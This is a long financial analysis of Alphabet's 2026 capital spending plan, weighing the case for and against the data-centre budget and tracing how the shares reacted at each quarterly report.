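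Alphabet can use spare machines itself if Cloud customers need fewer than expected, which a company that only rents out computing can't do. This option is probably valuable when the forecasting error is small. If Cloud customers used 5% less than expected, for example, DeepMind could run more experiments. But Alphabet expected to give Cloud just over half of its AI computing in 2026, so if all of that demand disappeared, the rest of the company would have to more than double its own use to keep the machines busy. It could probably find things to run, but they might earn far less than paying customers would have. And if demand for AI fell across all of Alphabet's businesses at once, the company would have nowhere useful to move the capacity.

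Pichai's point about long useful lives applies better to buildings than to servers, which account for most of the spending. A surplus data centre building will still be useful if demand takes a few years to catch up, but the chips inside it will become outdated in that time.

### What the 78% fall in costs shows

Alphabet's executives argue that owning the chips, the data centres and the models makes each answer cheaper to produce. Ashkenazi said the company designs its TPUs and data centres around its own workloads. The day after the budget was announced, Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee wrote that Google's chips reduced its reliance on expensive and scarce Nvidia hardware (republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

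The most striking figure offered in support of the spending is a 78% fall in the cost of serving Gemini (running it for users, as opposed to training it) over 2025. Pichai didn't say how much of the fall, if any, came from owning the chips. When Sandler asked in February 2025 how much cheaper Google's TPUs were than other cloud companies' machines, Pichai claimed "a meaningful advantage" but gave no figure. He also said that Google passes the difference on in its prices, so customers get part of the benefit.

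The fall in costs could even justify a smaller budget. If each unit of work costs 78% less, the same money pays for about 4.5 times as much work, so a company whose usage grew less than 4.5-fold could spend less on serving.

Pichai had already answered this objection in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek alarmed investors with cheap, capable models. He said that the cost of using AI would keep falling, which would make more uses feasible, and that this was why Google was investing. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

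It applies to Gemini only if usage grew more than 4.5-fold over the year. Alphabet didn't publish that number, but two others allow a rough check. On Alphabet's February call, Pichai said that customers using its models directly through its programming interface were processing over 10 billion tokens a minute, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.) That is about 43% growth in three months, which would multiply usage by about 4.2 if it continued for a full year, not quite enough to offset the fall in costs. Pichai also said that revenue from Cloud products built on Google's generative models had grown nearly 400% in a year, or almost fivefold. If prices stayed level, usage grew by the same amount, which is slightly more than enough. If prices fell, usage grew faster than revenue.

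On these figures, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the total cost of serving Gemini to Cloud customers may not have changed much. The estimate is crude, because one quarter's growth may not be typical, especially since Google launched Gemini 3 that quarter, and Pichai didn't say whether the "unit" in his unit costs was a token or a whole answer. Neither figure includes the Gemini app or the AI answers in Search, where usage was also growing. Still, cheaper answers alone don't seem to explain why Alphabet needed to double its capex.

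Much of the need must have come from work that the 78% doesn't cover, such as training new models and renting machines to companies like Anthropic. Those companies run their own models, so they need just as many chips when Gemini becomes cheaper to serve.

Google also planned to grow through efficiency. Amin Vahdat, who runs its AI infrastructure, told the November staff meeting that Google had to double its serving capacity every six months, which means quadrupling it every year. The 2026 budget was about as large as the previous three years' capex combined, so at constant prices and efficiency it could at most have roughly doubled the stock of equipment. If Vahdat's target was realistic, Google needed both that spending and a further doubling from getting more work out of each dollar. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company was relying on better hardware, software and models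 as well as new investment.

### The analysts and shareholders who agreed

Many analysts backed the plan within a day or so. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said it helped Alphabet justify the increase that Cloud had grown faster than Microsoft's Azure for the first time in several years (Reuters, *Alphabet says capital spending in 2026 could double, cloud business booms*, 2026). Ethan Feller of Zacks Investment Research said "They showed us" about Cloud's 48% growth and rising margins.

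Molla collected several more endorsements in *Analysts like Google's earnings report, even if investors didn't*. Deutsche Bank's analysts argued that the spending would build a "moat" of infrastructure that few companies, if any, could copy. They also argued that Alphabet was best placed to make money from this infrastructure because it could use it for advertising, subscriptions and Cloud. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected the largest technology companies to pull further ahead of smaller ones. Dan Ives of Wedbush thought the budget would probably squeeze profit margins but support long-term growth.

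Deutsche Bank adds to Alphabet's own argument by treating the size of the budget as an advantage in itself. That advantage is stronger over smaller companies that can't afford to match the spending than over Amazon, which planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026.

Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar called the plan a "vote of confidence in AI demand". That is a reasonable reading, since Alphabet knows more about its customers than outsiders do, but it would be circular to then use the demand inferred from the budget to justify the budget. The analysts who endorsed the plan were also mostly citing the same few figures from the same earnings report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

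Wedgewood Partners, an investment firm that kept Alphabet among its largest holdings, told its clients that the capex plans were "fully justified", according to Insider Monkey's *What Makes Alphabet (GOOG) a Long-Term Holding?* (2026). One of its reasons was Alphabet's history of high returns on invested capital. Alphabet earned most of those returns when capex was a much smaller share of revenue, so they may be a poor guide to returns on the 2026 spending.

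Miami Herald's *Berkshire doubles down on Alphabet under Greg Abel* (2026) reports that Berkshire Hathaway more than tripled its Alphabet holding between January and March 2026, to roughly $17 billion. The filing lists Berkshire's holdings at the end of March but not its reasons for buying, and Berkshire may have bought some of the shares before the budget was public.

### What outsiders could check in February

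Outsiders could check much of the argument about Cloud because Alphabet's accounts showed Cloud's revenue, profit and the value of its signed contracts. They could not see how many customers the company was turning away, or how much of the reported shortage came from its own teams. The accounts also did not show how much computing DeepMind and Search had requested. Unlike Cloud's requests, theirs had no outside customers committed to paying for them.

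Public records showed the 2025 overshoot, but not how much of it came from early deliveries and how much from new demand. Gemini's prices were also public, but a low price can reflect a willingness to lose money as easily as a low cost. Investors had only the executives' word for the 78% figure and for how easily capacity could move between businesses.

Alphabet couldn't check the claim about underinvesting either, because it can't know what would have happened if Google had spent less. Investors reacted badly in the years when Google seemed to be falling behind. But those scares began with a competitor's chatbot, a mistake in an advertisement and a witness's testimony, and more data centres would not have prevented any of them.

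## The case that the budget is too large

Most of the analysts who had doubts about the February budget agreed that Alphabet's business was doing well. Brian White of Monness praised Alphabet's advertising and cloud growth but kept a neutral rating on the shares, citing a difficult economy and intense competition (Kumar, *Alphabet stock declines 2% as Wall Street flags near-term risks*, 2026). Jordan Klein of Mizuho's trading desk liked the shares but thought the spending forecast had struck investors as "scary" (Bary and Ji, *Why Alphabet's stock is falling despite booming cloud growth*, 2026).

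Fund managers had similar doubts about companies in general. Bank of America's February survey covered 162 managers who oversaw $440 billion, according to Cyprus Mail (2026), and a record share of them said companies were spending too aggressively. Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026) puts that share at about 35%. The Barron's article *AI Spending by U.S. Companies Have Fund Managers Looking Overseas for Stocks* (2026) gives the same figure for managers who wanted companies to strengthen their balance sheets instead of investing more. Either way, they were a minority, and the managers as a group were more bullish than at any time since June 2021.

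Some of these worries could prove right without the others, although people often group them all as fear of an AI bubble. For example, Alphabet could run short of cash even if its data centres earned excellent returns, or it could pay for them comfortably and earn very little.

### A budget larger than a year's cash

Alphabet's capex was 32% of its operating cash flow in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. The $175–185 billion it planned in February for 2026 equals 106% to 112% of 2025's operating cash flow of $164.7 billion.

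Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt, one of the few analysts who didn't recommend buying the shares, wrote that free cash flow could fall more than 90% in 2026, to around $5 billion. If capital spending is at the midpoint of Alphabet's range, that implies operating cash flow of about $185 billion, 12% more than in 2025, so the drop would come from higher capital spending rather than a weaker business.

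Buybacks, which give each remaining share a claim on more of the profit, were the obvious thing to cut. Alphabet spent $5.5 billion on buybacks and $2.5 billion on dividends in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, a year of dividends costs $10 billion, twice the free cash flow Crockett expected, so Alphabet would have had to pay for any buybacks from savings or borrowing.

A longer-term concern was that Alphabet would come to depend on outside funding. A company that pays for its investments out of its own cash doesn't need to persuade lenders or new shareholders that they are wise. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, argued in *Financing the AI boom* that AI investment was becoming too large for companies to fund from their own cash and that they would have to turn to debt. They thought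 that the risks to the wider economy were moderate, but that the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

Ashkenazi replied on the February call that Alphabet would invest "in a fiscally responsible way" and keep its finances very healthy. It had $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025, against $46.5 billion of long-term debt, so it could have covered a shortfall of $10–20 billion several times over. It was also under less strain than its rivals, since its capex was the smallest relative to cash flow among the largest cloud companies, according to Axios' *Alphabet keeps the AI spending frenzy going* (2026). This should reassure anyone who feared for Alphabet's solvency, but not shareholders who wanted the buybacks to continue.

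Free cash flow is the obvious test of this objection, and so far the critics have been right. It was about $10 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and minus $5.9 billion in the second, according to Futuriom's *Google Raises Capex, Wall Street Sells* (2026). Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026) notes that this was Alphabet's first negative figure in 22 years as a public company, and that it bought back no shares in either quarter. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) reports third-quarter capex of $51.4 billion, which was $9.1 billion more than operating cash flow. Free cash flow for the nine months therefore totals about minus $5 billion. Crockett's forecast, which looked pessimistic in February, may prove too optimistic, although Alphabet has since raised its budget.

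### Returns that are unproven and years away

Spending can be affordable and still be a poor investment. Kumar describes investors shifting their attention from Alphabet's earnings growth to how long the payback would take. The delay matters even if the money eventually comes back. An investor who wants 10% a year needs $100 spent today to return $133 if the money arrives in three years, or $161 if it arrives in five.

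The amount was only part of the problem. Meta had announced a large increase of its own a week earlier, and its shares soared. Axios attributed the rise to Meta's explanation of how the spending was increasing its advertising revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that Bank of America's US equity strategists were pessimistic about the whole sector and expected an "AI air pocket" later in 2026.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) makes the case most bluntly. It notes that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capex in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026, and says they risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Alphabet's savings make bankruptcy a remote danger in any single year, but a company that kept spending at this rate for many years without increasing its profits would face that risk.

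Ashkenazi answered that the AI investments were "already delivering results across the business", most visibly in Cloud. Justin Post of Bank of America agreed and called the spending "high ROI" (return on investment). But those results came from much smaller budgets, and a company normally serves its most profitable customers first, so the next $180 billion could earn less than the last $90 billion.

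Cloud's later results weaken the objection. Its revenue grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026, and its operating profit of $8.8 billion beat analysts' expectations by 26%, according to Kataria's *Alphabet postQ* (2026). Growth reached 103% in the third quarter. But depreciation lags behind spending, so a better test will be Cloud's profits in 2027 and 2028, after most of the equipment in the 2026 budget is in use.

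### Rivals building at the same time

Alphabet was expanding at the same time as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. By the end of April, the four companies' combined capital spending looked likely to pass $700 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Goldman (2026), a reporter at Fortune. Even if each company is acting sensibly, the industry could end up with far too many data centres.

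Suppose two cloud companies, North and South, evenly split a market worth $100 billion over the next few years, after running costs. Either can build another data centre for $30 billion. If only one builds, it can offer customers more and wins $90 billion of the business, leaving $10 billion for the other. If both build, they still split the market evenly. The table shows what each company keeps after paying for construction, in billions of dollars.

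| | South doesn't build | South builds |
|---|---|---|
| **North doesn't build** | North 50, South 50 | North 10, South 60 |
| **North builds** | North 60, South 10 | North 20, South 20 |

If South holds back, North keeps $60 billion by building and $50 billion by holding back. If South builds, North keeps $20 billion by building and $10 billion by holding back. North should therefore build in either case, and so should South. But when both build, each keeps $20 billion, instead of the $50 billion each would have kept if neither had built. Pichai's claim that underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting would be true for both companies. It could therefore be true for Alphabet even if the industry as a whole is building too much.

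The example fails if demand grows enough. Suppose the two new data centres let the companies serve customers they would otherwise have turned away, and those customers bring in another $80 billion. Each company then collects $90 billion and keeps $60 billion after paying for its data centre, more than before. The companies break even at $60 billion of new business, the combined cost of the two data centres.

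Different costs can also end the race. If South had to pay $45 billion for its data centre, it would be worse off building whether or not North built. It would keep $45 billion instead of $50 billion if North didn't build, and $5 billion instead of $10 billion if North did, so only North would build. Neither company would lose anything when both built if each could use its surplus capacity for $30 billion worth of its own work.

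Alphabet has some claim to all three exceptions. The evidence is best for demand, which still exceeded Alphabet's capacity in July 2026. Kataria reports that Alphabet was renting capacity from other companies at a higher cost than its own, which it would be unlikely to do in a glut. On costs, Klein said of Google's TPUs that "no one else has this (yet)". Reuse is the weakest exception because it helps little if demand falls everywhere at once.

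A shortage of computing capacity in 2026 could still be followed by a glut in 2028. Cloud companies are ordering now for later years, and if a customer asks several of them for the same capacity, each may count that demand in its forecast.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, estimates AI investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times that level if customers respond less to lower prices. "Efficient" here means best for society as a whole, so a company could overinvest in this sense and still make money. The estimates come from a model calibrated with data from company accounts and disclosed deals. It assumes that companies are competing for a few dominant positions that bring most of the rewards. If AI customers instead spread their business among many suppliers, the companies have less reason to race.

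Falling prices for rented computing, or idle machines at several cloud companies at once, would confirm the objection. If Google Cloud's margins don't fall after the data centres now under construction open, that would count heavily against it.

### The railway and telecoms booms

The BIS compared the AI boom with earlier ones in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June. Lichtenberg (2026) lists the precedents as the canals of the 1830s, Britain's railways in the 1840s and the dot-com boom that ended in 2000. The main similarity is that the technology was useful each time, but investors put in more money than it could repay soon enough. According to the BIS, quoted in Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026), investment eventually reversed, causing recessions.

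In Britain, investment rose from 5% of GDP to 13% between 1844 and 1847, then fell by half when the railway bubble burst, and unemployment doubled (The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*). Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies past bubbles, told Transformer that the railway companies had underestimated their costs and construction times (*What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*). In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid tens of millions of miles of fibre-optic cable across America, far more than the internet needed at the time. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value.

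The main difference is the source of the money. Much of the money for data centres had so far come from big technology companies' profits, The Economist wrote in September 2025 (quoted in englundmacro, 2025). If investment funded this way fails, the losses fall mainly on the shareholders of very profitable companies. When a British railway bubble burst in the 1860s, banks took large losses and a credit crunch followed. The difference shrank during 2026 as the technology companies borrowed more. Alphabet's debt rose from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in a year, according to Futuriom.

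The railway mania at least left England with the backbone of its rail network, which could still be used even if it took decades to attract enough passengers. But Alphabet's servers will last only about six years, and some critics think even that estimate is too long. The servers are also specialised, and *The AI investment race* describes how companies in a bust could all try to sell the same kind of hardware at once, pushing down its price and deepening their losses, especially if they had borrowed to buy it.

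### Paying more for the same computing

The objection about component prices is that Alphabet might get too little computing for its money, which is almost the reverse of the objection about overcapacity. If prices rose 20%, $180 billion would buy only what $150 billion had bought before. Ashkenazi warned about component prices in February.

The clearest figure comes from Microsoft, which tied $25 billion of its $190 billion capital budget for 2026, about 13%, to higher component prices, according to Particle.news' *Tech Giants Map $725 Billion AI Buildout* (2026). The same share of Alphabet's February budget would be about $24 billion, but this is only a rough guide because the two companies buy different equipment under different contracts. Designing its own chips gives Alphabet partial protection at best, since TPUs also need memory that it has to buy from other firms.

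Ashkenazi replied that Alphabet looks for savings throughout its technical infrastructure. Any savings could offset higher prices for parts, but competitors can look for savings too, and a company that waits until prices fall will pay less for its machines than one that bought at the peak.

Shortages were still common in the autumn. Intel said a lack of memory, packaging and other components was holding back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Scarce parts raise costs but also limit how fast the whole industry can build, which makes a glut less likely in the short run. The critics were right if the later increases in Alphabet's forecast went mostly to higher prices rather than additional machines, so investors need to know how each increase was split between the two.

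### Whether AI answers weaken Search

The plan depends on advertising. In the last quarter of 2025, Google Services, which includes Search, YouTube and subscriptions, made an operating profit of $40.1 billion, and Cloud made $5.3 billion. Losses in other parts of the company reduced Alphabet's total to $35.9 billion.

Besides the older fear that people will leave Google for chatbots, there is a newer one that Google's own AI answers will satisfy them before they click on an advert. Alphabet would then be spending heavily on a product that costs more to run than a page of links and earns less. In February Alphabet was still in the early stages of working out how to earn money from AI Mode, the conversational version of Search. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said on the earnings call that the company was testing adverts below the AI's response.

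Schindler also argued that AI would bring in more advertising. Gemini interprets long, complicated searches better than earlier systems did, so Google can show relevant adverts on searches that had been hard to make money from. Pichai said people were using Search more than ever. Search revenue had grown 17% in the quarter, which persuaded some outsiders. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet to jack up AI spending* (2026) quotes Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, as saying that Google was "spending into strength and differentiation, not spending to stay relevant".

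Search revenue growth was 17% in the second quarter of 2026 (Capital Brief, 2026) but slowed to 12% in the third. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said that investors worried about AI taking business from Search needed to see its growth speed up (Huamani, 2026). Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. If so, revenue per search was either falling or growing more slowly than before, as the objection predicts. But Alphabet had warned in July that comparisons with the previous year would get harder and that exchange rates would hurt advertising revenue, so one slower quarter is weak evidence that AI answers caused the slowdown.

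## How the budget grew during 2026 and how the shares reacted

Alphabet raised its 2026 capital spending forecast twice after February, to $180–190 billion in April and $195–205 billion in July. The midpoint rose by 11%, from $180 billion to $200 billion. The shares rose after the April increase and had their largest fall in October, when Alphabet left the forecast unchanged.

### February: a large surprise and a small fall

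According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the spending Alphabet forecast on 4 February was roughly $60 billion more than analysts had expected and was mainly for Google DeepMind and Cloud customers.

The results Alphabet published with the spending plan beat analysts' forecasts. Revenue was $113.8 billion against a forecast of $111.4 billion, earnings were $2.82 a share against $2.65, and Cloud revenue was $17.7 billion against $16.2 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc.

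Kumar reported that the shares fell 2%. Aarin Chiekrie, an analyst at the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, said that strong cloud growth at Alphabet and Amazon had not been "enough to distract markets from their ballooning capital investment plans".

### April: Intersect, not Wiz

On 29 April Alphabet raised both ends of the range by $5 billion. Press reports differed on whether the increase was because of Wiz or Intersect, the two acquisitions Alphabet had completed in March.

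Ashkenazi said the new range was higher "to now include investment related to the acquisition of Intersect", according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Transcript* (2026). She had discussed Wiz just before that, which may explain why the two acquisitions were confused, but she said only that Wiz would become part of Google Cloud and slightly reduce Cloud's profit margin for the rest of the year.

The $5 billion increase is probably for building Intersect's projects, though Ashkenazi didn't itemise it. Alphabet paid a similar amount for Intersect itself, but capex excludes the price of acquisitions. The increase was not a sign that Alphabet's existing businesses needed more computing than they had needed in February, or that components had become more expensive.

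Analysts had expected $179.3 billion on average before the April report, according to S&P Global, so the new midpoint was less than $6 billion above their forecast. Ashkenazi's statement that Alphabet expected capex in 2027 to "significantly increase compared to 2026" was probably bigger news, though she gave no figure.

The shares rose anyway. Cloud's revenue had grown 63% and Search's 19%, and the backlog of signed contracts had nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked whether Alphabet was spending enough to serve that backlog. Pichai repeated that a shortage of computing capacity was holding back Cloud's revenue.

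### July: a larger increase and a 7% fall

Alphabet raised both ends of the range by another $15 billion on 22 July. According to w.media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet’s 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion* (2026), Ashkenazi said the company was speeding up the delivery of capacity to meet demand, but she didn't specify which demand. "We're still in a supply-constrained environment," she told analysts.

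SpaceX was one of the outside suppliers from which Alphabet was renting capacity for large customers, according to the summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). We can't tell from this how much of the $15 billion was for extra machines and how much was for higher prices.

The shares were down a little more than 2% in late trading that evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and fell 7% the next day. Capital Brief reports that the selling accelerated after Ashkenazi announced the new range. But the SiliconANGLE article that gave the 2% figure already quoted her remarks from the call, so investors may have had a night to consider them before much of the fall.

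The shares fell in July even though revenue was $119.8 billion, about 2.5% above the target, and Cloud revenue was 10% above the consensus, according to S&P Global (2026). That fall is therefore the best evidence that the budget itself worried investors. It is not conclusive, because Alphabet also reported its first negative free cash flow that day, and news of the Gemini 3.5 Pro delay was less than a week old.

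### October: no increase and the largest fall

On 28 October Alphabet kept its spending range at $195–205 billion. It had spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $55.1 billion analysts had expected, according to *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026). The lower figure should have slightly relieved anyone who only wanted Alphabet to spend less.

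Instead, the shares fell after hours, by more than 9% according to Wheatley, more than 10% according to Huamani and more than 11% according to Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. The reporters probably checked the price at different times. The next day the shares closed 12.64% lower at $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). That was about 15% below the price they had reached on 12 January.

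Alphabet's market value fell by more than $500 billion, from $3.97 trillion to $3.46 trillion. EconoTimes reports that the Associated Press called it the company's worst trading day in more than 20 years.

Cloud's revenue had grown 103%, but most of the other results were disappointing. Earnings were $2.12 a share, against a forecast of about $3.01. An $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's investments in other companies accounted for 55 cents of the gap. Even without that loss, earnings would have been about 11% below the forecast. Operating profit, which excludes gains and losses on such investments, was $40.6 billion, about 6% less than analysts expected. Total revenue was at most half a percent below forecasts.

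Search revenue grew 12%, while analysts had expected 15%. Schindler mainly blamed exchange rates for the slowdown from the previous quarter, but also said AI Mode was earning less from advertising. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) presented AI search's trouble earning money as the main reason for the fall.

Analysts disagreed about which of these problems mattered. Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst, dismissed the investment loss as "accounting noise" and thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for AI with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. Thomas Monteiro of Investing.com was more worried about operating profit. He said AI spending had previously hurt only cash flow but was now reducing profits too. Dan Ives remained bullish and thought Cloud's growth mattered more than the weaker Search figure.

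Lango and Monteiro both objected to the cost of the AI spending, even though Alphabet hadn't raised its forecast. A budget can become harder to afford without growing if the businesses that fund it earn less than expected.

### The fourth quarter has to be the largest by far

The table uses quarterly capex figures from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the last row shows how much Alphabet would have to spend to finish 2026 within its capex range.

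| Quarter | Capex | Increase from the previous quarter | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 27.9 | 3.9 | 24% |
| Q1 2026 | 35.7 | 7.8 | 32% |
| Q2 2026 | 44.9 | 9.3 | 37% |
| Q3 2026 | 51.4 | 6.4 | 40% |
| Q4 2026, needed | 63–73 | 11.7–21.7 | not yet known |

Capex for the first three quarters of 2026 adds up to $132 billion. A full-year total of $195–205 billion would therefore require $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, 23% to 42% more than in the third.

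If Alphabet spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year would be about $183 billion, within the $175–185 billion range it gave in February. So the July increase, which investors strongly disliked, had not yet clearly shown up in the spending by the end of September. Whether it does in 2026 depends almost entirely on the fourth quarter.

To reach even the bottom of the range, Alphabet would need a larger dollar increase in capex than in any earlier quarter of 2026. If capex rose by $9.3 billion again, the year's total would be about $193 billion, just below the range.

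At the midpoint, Alphabet would spend $68 billion in the quarter. If about 60% of that went on servers, as in 2025 and in the first quarter of 2026, the servers would cost about $41 billion, roughly three-quarters of what it spent on servers in all of 2025. Suppliers would have to deliver the chips and other parts by December, and Alphabet would need finished buildings with enough power to run them.

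Some of the increase could come from the timing of payments, for example if Alphabet paid in October for machines that arrived in September. Late payments or late deliveries could also explain why third-quarter capital spending was $3.7 billion below analysts' forecast.

The target is more plausible than it looks from the table. Ashkenazi reaffirmed the range almost a month into the quarter, when she presumably knew what Alphabet had ordered and which bills were due. But spending seems more likely to land near the bottom of the range, as it did in 2025, than near the top.

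Alphabet would need at least $63 billion of operating cash flow to avoid a third consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow. It generated $42.3 billion in the third quarter and about $52 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

Capex also leaves out some of what Alphabet spends on AI hardware. In 2026 it began selling TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centres, and goods made for sale count as inventory, not as property and equipment. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September, according to Rijo. Alphabet didn't explain the increase, but unsold TPUs are the most likely cause.

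### The outlook for 2027

Alphabet has not published a capex range for 2027. In a June presentation to investors, the company repeated the April wording about a significant increase (Alphabet, 2026), and Ashkenazi used nearly the same words in October. She promised to give more detail on the fourth-quarter call.

In reports of the October call, Wheatley writes that Ashkenazi reiterated a plan to spend more than $300 billion, and Gerut says capex is expected to reach $300 billion. The Associated Press and EconoTimes mention only a significant increase. It is safer to treat the $300 billion as an outside estimate than as guidance, because Alphabet had avoided giving a figure in April and June and was still promising details later.

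The estimate is plausible, though. If Alphabet spends $63–73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and keeps spending at that rate, capex in 2027 would be $252–292 billion. Reaching $300 billion would take an average of $75 billion a quarter. That total would be $100 billion, or 50%, more than the midpoint for 2026. The increase would be slightly smaller than the $109 billion that the 2026 midpoint adds to 2025's total.

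Investors also learn less from the phrase "significantly increase" than it seems, because most of a large increase in 2027 would follow from the spending level Alphabet already plans to reach by December.

### What investors were objecting to

The next table compares the four reports. Growth rates are year over year for the latest quarter, and dollar amounts are in billions.

| | 4 February | 29 April | 22 July | 28 October |
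|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex forecast for 2026 | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Cloud revenue growth | 48% | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Search revenue growth | 17% | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| Free cash flow in the quarter | 24.6 | 10.1 | −5.9 | −9.1 |
| Share price reaction | Down about 2% | Up | Down about 7% | Down 12.6% |

Investors' dislike of a bigger budget doesn't explain the falls in the share price well. The shares fell about 2% in February, when the forecast was about $60 billion higher than expected, and six times as much in October, when the forecast was unchanged.

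Alphabet was worth about $4 trillion in February, so if investors had believed that all $60 billion of the unexpected capex would be wasted, the company would have been worth 1.5% less to them. The actual fall was close to that, although the good results should have pushed the shares up at the same time.

The 7% fall in July took about $280 billion off the value of a company worth around $4 trillion. Wasting the extra $15 billion would have justified a fall of less than half a percent. Even if Alphabet spent an extra $15 billion every year forever and got nothing back, the cost in today's money would be about $150 billion for an investor who requires a 10% return. So investors must have expected much larger increases in later years, or have been reacting partly to something else.

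The October fall in the shares is even harder to explain by the budget alone. Alphabet's advertising revenue was $1.4 billion below the LSEG consensus, which is also tiny compared with the $500 billion loss in market value. The fall makes more sense if investors lowered their advertising forecasts for many years ahead while still expecting the heavy spending to continue.

My best guess is that investors tolerate the budget as long as the older businesses grow fast enough to help pay for it. The shares rose when Search growth was highest and fell furthest when it was lowest. This would also explain why the shares rose after the increase of October 2025.

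Problems with Google's models are a weaker explanation for the falls in the share price. The Gemini delay may have contributed to July's fall, but the models had recovered by late October, when the shares fell much further.

Four dates are very weak evidence for any of this. Cloud growth sped up in every report, and the two largest share price falls came when it was fastest, but that doesn't show that investors dislike Cloud growth. Four reactions can be ordered in 24 ways, so a measure that has nothing to do with the share price will match their order perfectly about once in 24 tries. Testing six unrelated measures gives a better than one in five chance that at least one will match.

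The size of each reaction also depends on what investors expected beforehand, which the growth rates don't measure, and on how the rest of the stock market moved that day. In October, for example, Microsoft released its results at almost the same time as Alphabet.

Minute-by-minute share prices would help separate the reaction to the results from the reaction to the spending plans, because Alphabet publishes its results before Ashkenazi discusses the outlook on the call. A fall that began during her remarks, rather than with the press release, would suggest that investors were reacting to the spending plans. The same problem will arise with the fourth-quarter report, because she plans to give the details for 2027 on the same call as the results for Search, Cloud and cash flow.

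## Whether customers will use and pay for the capacity

Cloud customers pay Alphabet directly for computing, so its accounts show that demand fairly well. People who search on Google pay nothing, and Alphabet has to recover the cost of answering them mainly from advertisers. In 2026, Cloud's growth rose every quarter, while Search's growth peaked in the first quarter and fell to 12% by the third.

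### Cloud's sales and profit

The table combines earlier figures for the end of 2025 with those in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Kataria's review of the second quarter and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Dollar amounts are in billions, and growth is year over year.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue | Growth | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
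| Q4 2025 | 17.7 | 48% | 5.3 | 30.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 20.0 | 63% | 6.6 | 32.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 24.8 | 82% | 8.8 | 35.6% |
| Q3 2026 | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 | 36.2% |

Analysts had expected growth of about 50% in the first quarter, according to Capital Brief. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed the second quarter's growth to AI infrastructure (the machines customers rent) and AI solutions (services built on AI models).

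Cloud's margin rose along with its sales. Third-quarter revenue was about $15.6 billion higher than a year earlier and operating profit was $7.5 billion higher, so Cloud earned about 48 cents of operating profit on each additional dollar of revenue. According to Gerut, Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote that investors had worried the margin had peaked in the second quarter. These figures do not yet include depreciation on the newest machines, so they are better evidence of what customers will pay than of the eventual return.

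Customers were also using what they bought. In April, Pichai said they were processing more than 16 billion tokens a minute through direct access to Google's models, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. By October they were processing almost 32 billion a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the earnings call.

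Pichai also said in April that customers had outpaced their initial commitments by 45%. On average, then, they had not signed larger contracts than they could use.

In June, Google agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for US$920 million a month until mid-2029, according to *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026). The total is about US$30 billion, which the headline gives in Singapore dollars. A Google Cloud spokesperson said the deal would help the company meet demand.

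Rented capacity costs Google more than its own, and Alphabet expected that using more of it would reduce Cloud's margin in the fourth quarter. If Google charged its customers what it paid SpaceX for capacity, about $2.8 billion a quarter, Cloud's profit would stay the same but its margin would fall from 36% to 33%, based on third-quarter figures. A lower margin in the next report would therefore not show, on its own, that demand had weakened.

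### Selling TPUs instead of renting them out

Google Cloud now sells TPUs outright for customers to install in their own data centres. Thomas Kurian, its chief executive, said in October that these customers buy a whole system, including the software. TPU system sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the quarter's growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026).

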